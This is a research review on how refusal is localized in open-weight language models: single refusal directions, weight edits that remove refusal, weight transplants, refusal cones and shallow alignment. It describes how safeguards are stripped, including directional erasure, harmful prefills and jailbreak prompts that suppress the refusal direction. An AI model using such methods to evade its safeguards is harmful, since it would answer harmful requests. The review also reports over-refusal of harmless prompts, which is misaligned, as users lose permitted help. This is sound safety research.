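# Why refusal is concentrated enough in language model weights to edit away

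## What does it mean for refusal to be concentrated in a model's weights?

Chat assistants run on large language models, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. In many of these open-weight models, a very small change to the weights can stop the refusals, while the altered model answers ordinary questions about as well as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists easily removed safeguards among the distinct challenges of open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall a model after release.

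People often say that refusal can be edited away because it is concentrated in a small part of the model. "Concentrated" can mean several things, and one can be true of a model when the others are not.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and the world but no training to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, the model then learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives higher scores for better ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference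 Optimization* (2026) describes these steps, in this order, for the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't have to be a separate stage. In OLMo 3, the safety examples are mixed with examples of chat, mathematics and logic puzzles, and they make up a small part of post-training, which is itself small compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for OLMo 3's pretraining and 45 billion for its post-training, less than one percent as many. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down.

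The effect on behavior is still large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared released versions of the OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights on SORRY-Bench, a test of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the final instruction-following model did so 3.9% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning alone had lowered the rate to 3.0%, and preference optimization then raised it.

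### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The weight update from a stage of training is the weights after that stage minus the weights before it. Activations are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes while it reads a prompt, so they change with every prompt. Much of the evidence about refusal comes from activations, but this report tries to explain a change to weights.

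Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts communicate. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a numerical code for the token. Each part reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), slightly shortened, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

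$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting code and the sum runs over everything that the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A direction in this space is a particular pattern across those entries, and an activation can lie far along it or hardly at all. To find a direction connected with refusal, researchers take the average activation on a set of harmful prompts, $\mu$, and the average on a set of harmless prompts, $\nu$, at the same layer and token position. The direction is the difference:

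$$r = \mu - \nu.$$

Suppose the stream had only two entries, with an average of (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so the averages would differ only in the first entry. $r$ is a refusal direction if the model's state along $r$ largely determines whether the model refuses.

The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts doesn't by itself isolate refusal, because the prompts also differ in subject and danger. Some later work therefore compares a refusal set with a non-refusal set. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes the difference between the two sets either at the end of the prompt or over all the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

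### Rank and stable rank

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Its rank is the number of independent directions in its output: a matrix of rank one can only produce multiples of a single vector, whatever goes in. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank 3 because its output can vary in three independent ways. Nearly all of its magnitude lies in one of them, but rank doesn't measure this. If the two 1s shrank to 0.001, the rank would still be 3. It would drop to 1 only if both were exactly zero.

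Stable rank is a measure of how evenly a matrix's size is spread over its directions. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as

$$\text{srank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of the entries, here 100 + 1 + 1 = 102. The denominator is the square of the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. That factor is 10, so the denominator is 100 and the stable rank is 1.02. If the 10 were a 1, the stable rank would be 3. The stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it changes smoothly as the entries change.

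*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that in nearly every well-trained network, all the weight matrices kept full rank while their stable rank shrank. So knowing that a weight update has full rank doesn't tell us whether a few directions account for most of its effect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the largest rank-one component of each update, scaled up to the size of the full update, and reported that this component accounts for most of the gains in reasoning ability from training.

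### One direction in thirteen models

The concentration of refusal became a research question in 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they used the difference of averages to find one direction that controlled refusal. When they erased it from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

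The second half of the experiment addresses the concern that the subtraction found a direction that only correlates with refusal. If that were true, removing or adding the direction would not change the model's behavior.

A matching change to the weights had the same effect as erasing the direction from the activations, and it did little harm to other abilities. The altered Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, compared with 79.9% for the original. On grade-school mathematics it scored 90.8%, compared with 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. The largest model in every family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

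A fact about activations can carry over to weights because each layer writes to the residual stream linearly, by multiplying by a weight matrix and adding the result. The part of that matrix that writes along any one direction has rank one. So a behavior that depends on one direction in the stream depends on a rank-one part of each matrix that writes to the stream.

Even if refusal depends on one direction, safety training may not have made a low-rank change. Training might alter many weights in many independent ways and still leave the model with a behavior that depends on one direction. What training changed therefore has to be measured separately from what the resulting behavior depends on.

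Arditi and colleagues call their finding an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or later models. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Even among the 13 models, changing the direction did not always fully control refusal. On another set of harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) but only 22.6% of the time with it. Newer work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that there is more than one direction. Another question is whether base models already have the direction.

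### Four senses of "concentrated"

| Sense | What researchers count | Refusal is concentrated if |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | Individual weights or neurons | A small share of them carries it |
| Few directions | Independent directions in the activations or in a weight matrix | One direction, or a handful, carries it |
| Few token positions | Places in the prompt and the reply | The opening tokens of the reply largely settle it |
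| One decision point | Steps between reading a request and answering it | One internal switch turns it on, with no backup |

One matrix can use more parameters than another but have fewer independent directions, or a lower rank. A 4-by-4 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has only 4 nonzero entries but rank 4, while a 4-by-4 matrix filled with 1s has rank 1. The single refusal direction resembles the filled matrix more than the diagonal one, because a rank-one part of a weight matrix can involve nearly every entry.

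Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, they found that about 3% of the parameters, and about 2.5% of the ranks (directions within the weight matrices), mattered for refusing but not for general tasks. Mathematically, the two figures need not be close. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also supports the few-parameters sense, locating refusal mostly in the MLPs of certain middle layers.

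The two counts disagree sharply for some weight updates. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference optimization. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, preference optimization left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, but the average rank of the updates was 99.8% of the maximum, meaning that the changes to relatively few weights spanned almost every available direction. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined.

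Part of that sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format, which loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that more than 99.4% of the weights had changed in the more precise 32-bit copies that the training software keeps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which accounts for the 16-bit format, still finds that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning does (typically 0.6% to 18.8%). A claim that training changed few parameters therefore needs to specify the precision used to measure the changes. Much of this evidence also comes from training on mathematics and other general skills, so it does not settle how safety training changes weights.

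Refusal could also be concentrated in a few token positions. Wei and colleagues note that an opening such as "Sure" or "I am sorry" strongly shapes the rest of a reply, and some measurements rely on this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), for example, scores refusal by the probability the model assigns to typical refusal words at the first token of its answer. If safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens, refusal is concentrated in position, whether the change involves one direction or hundreds. The experiment on the 13 models cannot show whether this is the case, because it erased the direction at every position at once.

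The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which preceded the paper, presents the idea of a single decision point most plainly. The team had first searched for a refusal circuit, a set of particular neurons and attention heads, but found only its rough outlines. They then proposed that many kinds of harmful request lead to one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. If they are right, this feature is a single point of failure, and removing it disables refusal even though other components connected with refusal remain.

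Many components can feed such a feature, and the erasure experiment removes all their contributions to it at once. In the smallest of their 13 models, Arditi and colleagues examined eight attention heads that write strongly to the direction. The components that produce a single direction in the residual stream can therefore be quite redundant.

Conversely, refusal can be extremely concentrated by parameter count without any single component controlling it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, that mattered for refusing text requests. Disabling them lowered refusal by only 9% to 33%. Repeated searches also found backup neurons that stronger ones had masked. In one model, successive rounds found 76, then 22, then 7 neurons.

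## How concentrated is refusal when it is measured?

One way to locate refusal in a model's weights is to copy some of those weights into a similar model that doesn't refuse. If the copied weights are enough to produce refusal, the second model starts to refuse. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, from August 2026, reports such an experiment on two pairs of models. The models in each pair have the same architecture, so a weight matrix from one fits into the same place in the other.

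### Copying refusal from one model to another

In the first pair, the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. The donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second pair was two 32-layer Llama models. Its results are harder to interpret because the donor is derived from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the paper names the recipient only as Llama-3.1-8B. If the recipient is the base model, the copied weights include changes from the rest of Llama's post-training as well as from the safety training.

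The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, so the recipient should refuse almost none of them before any weights are copied and nearly all of them once every weight is copied. The main tests used up to 30 prompts each. The researchers then repeated the experiment on the first pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Weights copied from the donor | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
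|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 in each case | 0 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The researchers picked the harmless prompts by the same rule as the harmful ones, so these are all prompts that the donor wrongly refuses. The altered model's 33 refusals of them therefore don't mean that it would turn down a third of ordinary requests. The MLP weights brought over about three-fifths of the donor's justified refusals and a third of its mistaken ones, so in this pair the weights that carry refusal also carry much of the over-refusal.

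A transplant shows which weights are enough to produce refusal. Wei and colleagues had instead estimated that about 3% of the parameters are necessary for it, but those parameters may be far too few to produce refusal on their own.

### MLP weights or simply more weights?

The MLP weights restored 7.6 times as many refusals as the attention weights (61 against 8), but there are also about 7 times as many MLP weights. By the published dimensions of this Qwen architecture, each layer has three MLP matrices of 3,584 by 18,944 entries, or about 204 million weights, against about 29 million in its four attention matrices. Per weight, the two kinds restored about the same number of refusals, so the gap is not strong evidence that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs.

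The same experiment also allows a comparison between MLP and attention weights at nearly equal size. The researchers divided the MLPs of the Qwen pair into seven blocks of four layers and copied each block alone. Each block has about 815 million weights, and all the attention matrices in the model together have about 822 million. The blocks restored between 4 and 13 refusals each, about 8 on average. Copying all the attention weights together also restored 8.

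The comparison favors the MLPs more for the Llama pair. The MLPs have about four times as many weights as attention, and across three sets of 30 prompts, copying the MLP weights restored 42 refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 5. These numbers are small, and refusals need not rise in proportion to the weights copied. The evidence supports the claim that most of the transferable refusal is in the MLPs, where most of the weights are, which is weaker than the headline result suggests. Whether an MLP weight is more likely than an attention weight to carry refusal remains open.

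The evidence on depth also needs careful reading. To see how blocks work together, the researchers ran a greedy search. Starting from the unaltered recipient, they added whichever MLP block raised refusal the most, then the best of those remaining, until they had copied all of them. They did this for both pairs on three sets of harmful prompts, and the block with layers 8–11 was added first in all six searches.

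The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it sounds because two of the six comparisons needed a tiebreaker. On SGXSTest, one of the prompt sets, five blocks of the Qwen pair tied at 3 refusals out of 30, and all eight blocks of the Llama pair tied at zero. The tiebreaker was the number of safe answers that weren't outright refusals. On the other two sets, layers 8–11 came first in the Llama pair, with 2 refusals out of 30 on one and 1 out of 30 on the other.

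The larger test of the Qwen pair gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Layers 8–11 restored 13 of the 61 refusals, the most of any block, and layers 20–23 restored 11. An even spread over the seven blocks would be about 9 each. Refusal in this model is therefore somewhat concentrated in certain layers, but no small group of layers comes close to producing it alone.

### Why the parts don't add up

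When the researchers added blocks one at a time in the larger test, the number of refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61. The second block (layers 16–19) had restored at most 7 refusals alone, so the first two blocks would have restored no more than 20 together if their effects simply added up, but they restored 29. The fifth block had restored 8 alone but added only 2.

The block with layers 20–23 in the Llama pair is a more extreme case. Copying it alone restored no refusals on any of the three prompt sets. Adding it last on one set raised refusals from 12 to 21 out of 30, but on SGXSTest, where it was added seventh of eight, refusals fell from 8 to 4.

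One likely reason is that refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model refuses once some internal signal passes a threshold. Two blocks that each raise the signal a little may cause a refusal only when they act together, while a further block makes no difference on prompts where the signal is already past the threshold.

Layers also depend on each other. During the donor's training, each MLP adapted to the residual stream that the donor's earlier layers produced. In a hybrid model, it reads a stream written partly by the recipient's layers. A block that amplifies a refusal signal has little to amplify if the block that writes the signal is missing, and a block trained on different input may even interfere.

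Attention and MLP weights seem to depend on each other in the same way. Attention weights alone restored 61 of the donor's 100 refusals and MLP weights alone restored 8, which leaves about 30 that neither could restore on its own.

Some of the drops are probably noise. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a change from 64 to 61 means little. The search also exaggerates such drops because it keeps the best of several noisy scores at each step, which tends to favor lucky ones. The last step has no such advantage, since only one block remains. The drop from 8 to 4, and one from 24 to 19 in the Qwen pair, are larger, but both come from sets of only 30 prompts.

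A few layers can matter more than others without forming a refusal module that works by itself. Refusal in the donor model depends on an arrangement of many layers, but a small change could still be enough to break it.

### Do different kinds of harm use the same parts?

Refusal would also be less concentrated if a model had a separate mechanism for each kind of request. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct involved in refusing five kinds of request: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual.

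They ran the model twice on each harmful prompt, once followed by a typical refusal opening and once by a compliant one. They then estimated how much each MLP output channel contributed to the difference in the model's next-token predictions. An output channel is one of the 4,096 numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream. For each kind of harm, they kept the top-scoring 20% of channels, or 25,395 out of 126,976, and called this set a circuit.

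To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two random selections of 20% would share about 4% of all channels (0.2 × 0.2) and together cover 36%, which gives an index of about 0.11. The ten pairs of circuits scored between 0.540 and 0.609, with a mean of 0.571. At the mean, two circuits share about 73% of their channels.

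This overlap is far above chance, but some of it may not be specific to refusal. The team used the same refusal and compliance openings throughout, so some channels may score highly because of those phrases, whatever the request. Other channels may affect almost any output. A comparison with a circuit for an unrelated behavior would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, but the study doesn't include one. The team chose the 20% figure in advance, so it isn't a finding.

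The circuits are also in different places from the layers that stood out in the transplants. Most of the selected channels are in layers 1–6 and in the last layer, 31, with few in the middle of the network. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a channel may be important for refusal even if safety training never changed it. Kasliwal and colleagues looked for channels that influence refusal, including any that pretraining had already shaped, while the transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* could reveal only weights that differ between the donor and the recipient.

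In one control experiment, the team trained the selected channels to make the model refuse more often, then did the same with an equally large set of the lowest-scoring channels. In the Llama model, refusal of crime-related requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6% with the selected channels and to 65.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. For hate-related requests in Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 64.6% to 91.0% and 87.0%, respectively. Channels that contribute little to a model's existing refusals can evidently learn to produce new ones, so training could have put refusal elsewhere.

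### One direction or many?

Measurements of activations seem to contradict each other more directly. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controls refusal, and two later studies found several.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, covers 11 categories of request. Six involve safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things a model can't do, such as transcribing an audio file or speaking from personal experience. Two contain incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each category in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

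They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. The choice of prompts doesn't explain these low values, because when the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts in the same category, its similarity to the original was usually at least 0.95.

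Much of the variety comes from defining refusal broadly. The four categories from SORRY-Bench (crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice) had similarities between 0.73 and 0.92 with each other. The low values mostly involve requests that the model refuses because it lacks an ability or some information. Even a similarity of 0.5 means that two directions have a good deal in common, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

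The researchers then added each direction to the models' activations. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction they used. Rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, so results at a lower strength are more informative. At that lower strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts and 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The directions therefore differ in how strongly they increase refusal, but the researchers argue that they all involve the same trade-off, in which more refusal of harmful requests comes with more over-refusal.

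The choice of direction also affected the wording of refusals. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human led to refusals based on the model's limitations, while most of the safety directions led to refusals that mentioned harm or ethics. This pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B.

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. Lists this long probably include many features that barely separate the two groups, so the exact size of the shared core isn't very meaningful. But the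 erasure experiments also showed a shared core, since erasing a single direction computed from all the categories together stopped between 70% and 87% of refusals in the three models.

Directions from individual categories did much worse in that test. None stopped more than 14% of refusals in Gemma, although one stopped 73.5% in Qwen. These figures fit poorly with the paper's other finding that erasing the safety direction made refusal of safety-related requests collapse. It is therefore uncertain how much refusal a single category's direction controls, while the result for the combined direction is clearer.

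Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions. They started from a few perpendicular vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and considered every combination

$$\lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_n r_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

Because no coefficient is negative, the combinations fill a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The researchers trained the vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, then tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

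A direction belongs in the refusal cone if erasing it alone stops the model from refusing. This test implies that the directions in a five-dimensional cone are not backups for one another, even though there are infinitely many of them.

### Several directions without a backup

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several features, but they found that erasing one direction in each of four chat models sharply increased compliance with 200 harmful prompts. They conclude that the other features don't work as a backup. They call such a mechanism fail-open, meaning that the model answers when one part fails.

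Suppose a signal has to get past three gates to trigger a refusal. If the gates are in series (one behind another), closing any of them stops the signal, but if they are in parallel (side by side), the signal gets through as long as one is open. If each gate independently fails to open 10% of the time, the series arrangement works 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and the parallel one works 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of the time. Adding a fourth gate to the series would make it less reliable.

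In a simplified picture of activation space, a harmful prompt produces an activation of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions. The model adds the two values and refuses if the sum reaches a threshold.

| Situation | Sum | Refusal level 1.5 | Refusal level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 1 + 1 = 2 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful prompt, one direction erased | 0 + 1 = 1 | Answers | Refuses |
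| Harmless prompt | 0 + 0 = 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless prompt, 2 added along one direction | 2 + 0 = 2 | Refuses | Refuses |

At both levels, adding either direction causes refusal, even though the two have a cosine similarity of 0. This is similar to the result for the 11 categories. The levels differ only when one direction is missing. At a level of 1.5, the model needs both directions to refuse, while at 0.75 it still refuses with either one missing.

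The example also contains a refusal cone. At the level of 1.5, erasing any direction between the two original ones leaves a sum of at most 1, so the model answers. All of these directions control refusal, but the model computes only one sum. A cone alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has several independent ways to refuse.

Even at the lower level, erasing the direction halfway between the two removes both contributions at once, because the harmful prompt lies exactly along it. The direction that Arditi and colleagues erased is a difference of averages, so it too combines whatever features harmful prompts tend to activate. Erasing a single direction can therefore remove several features that contribute to refusal, if they usually become active together.

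Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction also matters when the model has not been altered. Coalson and Hong measured activations under six kinds of prompt designed to get around refusal and found that all six reduced activation along this direction, by as much as 83%.

They also showed how to distinguish having several refusal directions from having working redundancy. They compared two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained one to keep refusing while every refusal direction found so far was erased, and the other while only the latest was erased. They then identified ten directions in each version and added them one at a time to the activations for harmless prompts. Five directions in each version lowered compliance below 80%, so the two looked fairly similar by this measure.

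Then they erased one of the ten directions, then two, and so on up to all ten, while the models responded to harmful prompts. In the first version, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1% after all ten were erased. In the second, it rose steadily from 0% to 97%.

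## Is post-training only a thin layer over what pretraining built?

One influential explanation of why refusal is so easy to remove is that post-training is only a thin layer over pretraining. On this view, a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skills during pretraining, including the ability to write both harmful answers and refusals. Post-training only makes some of these behaviors more likely than others. Because the behaviors already exist, this takes a small change to the weights, and another small change can undo it while leaving everything from pretraining in place.

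The argument has two weak points. Post-training may do more than select among existing behaviors, and even if it doesn't, a change that adds little to a model could still spread widely over its weights.

### Where the idea came from

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The paper proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach that style and format. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

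Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and these were paired with full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The overall result is some evidence that refusal takes very little training, but without the base model's score on the same prompts, it is hard to tell how much the 13 examples contributed. The OLMo 3 base model, for example, already avoided unsafe answers to most SORRY-Bench requests.

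The LIMA results concern only behavior. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models whose skills they could specify exactly. In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts the a's in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. If the difference is always 2, a string with three a's must have five b's, so the model can keep counting a's and add 2.

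Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If the original skill computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper. They could often locate the wrapper in a few weights or neurons, and removing these returned the model to its original task. A simple classifier could still recover the original answer from the fine-tuned model's activations. A few steps of further training on the original kind of data also restored the old skill, much faster than would be expected if the model had to learn it anew. They found similar effects in small language models trained on children's stories.

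Refusal fits this picture if $f$ is the ability to write a harmful answer and $g$ turns that answer into a refusal. The researchers warned that training a model for an unrelated task could accidentally remove its safety wrapper. But their counting experiment makes a wrapper likely because they put a shortcut into the data. Adding 2 works only on strings with the fixed difference, whereas safety training has to work on a huge range of requests. Experiments on chat models are needed to tell whether their refusal is a wrapper of this kind.

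### How base and chat models differ, token by token

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions. The chat versions refuse in very uniform language. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's chat version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

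The researchers gave each base model and its chat version the same harmful instruction, followed by the same harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, assign to token $t$. Suppose a reply could begin only with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.79. If both models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is 0.

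In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. When a reply already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training that weakened refusal also changed the predictions for the first few tokens the most. Qi and colleagues call this concentration in the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment".

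The chat versions had been trained to hold a conversation as well as to be safe, so some of the difference at the first tokens may come from the conversational training. Running the same comparison on harmless requests would help separate the two effects.

A second experiment tested whether a base model can already produce a refusal. The researchers began its reply with a refusal phrase and let it write the rest. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a phrase, but only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the same phrase cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%, lower than the 2.1% for Gemma's chat version without a phrase. Four other phrases worked less well, but each brought both base models below 17%.

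Base models can continue a refusal once it has started, presumably because pretraining text contains many refusals. Safety training could therefore get much of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely. The training data do little to push it beyond that, since people rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

But in this experiment the researchers had already decided that the model should refuse, whereas a chat model has to determine for itself when to refuse. The test used only harmful instructions, and the same phrase would probably also make a base model decline to explain how to bake bread.

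### Learning to refuse without seeing any requests

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested how much of that decision a base model has to learn. They removed the requests from ordinary fine-tuning data and trained base models on the replies alone, a method they call response tuning. The models learned what an assistant's replies look like but got no examples of which reply goes with which request.

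The models still answered requests sensibly. After response tuning on one dataset, human judges found 97% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B acceptable, compared with 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% for the base model.

To test refusal, the researchers added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary replies from one of three datasets (Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA). They then measured how often the models refused unsafe requests from four test sets.

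| Base model | Ordinary replies from | Replies only, no refusals added | Replies only, 500 refusals added | Requests and replies, 500 refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | LIMA | 24% | 72% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dolly | 19% | 65% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Dolly | 36% | 76% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 21% | 45% | 90% |

In the best case, response tuning came within 4 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training data contained no harmful requests. On XSTest, the model refused 91% of the unsafe requests and 32% of harmless ones with similar wording, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. Most of what it needed to tell these requests apart must have come from pretraining.

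The rest of the table is less favorable to the thin-layer explanation. Pairing requests with refusals in training raised the refusal rate from 45% to 90% for the smaller model trained on Alpaca and by 28 points for the larger model trained on Dolly. The pairing evidently teaches models something that replies alone often don't.

The refusals in the training data also included explanations of the safety policy behind them. If a refusal mentions a weapon and the people it could hurt, a model could learn from the refusal itself which subjects to refuse. Training on refusals without explanations, such as "I can't help with that", would show how much the explanations contributed.

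An and colleagues also tested a base model without changing its weights, by putting four example replies, one of them a refusal, in its prompt. The model's responses scored about as well as when the prompt also included the matching requests, including on safety. However, the prompt also contained a written instruction to avoid harmful content, so the single refusal wasn't the model's only guidance.

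### Newer tests of the hypothesis

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have pointed out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance, and that retraining only the last step of the network isn't enough for mathematical reasoning. Part of this disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that gets a model to a chosen level of performance:

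$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights, $\theta$. The program has to contain everything the adaptation needs, such as a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers searched for short programs, each of which gives an upper limit on it.

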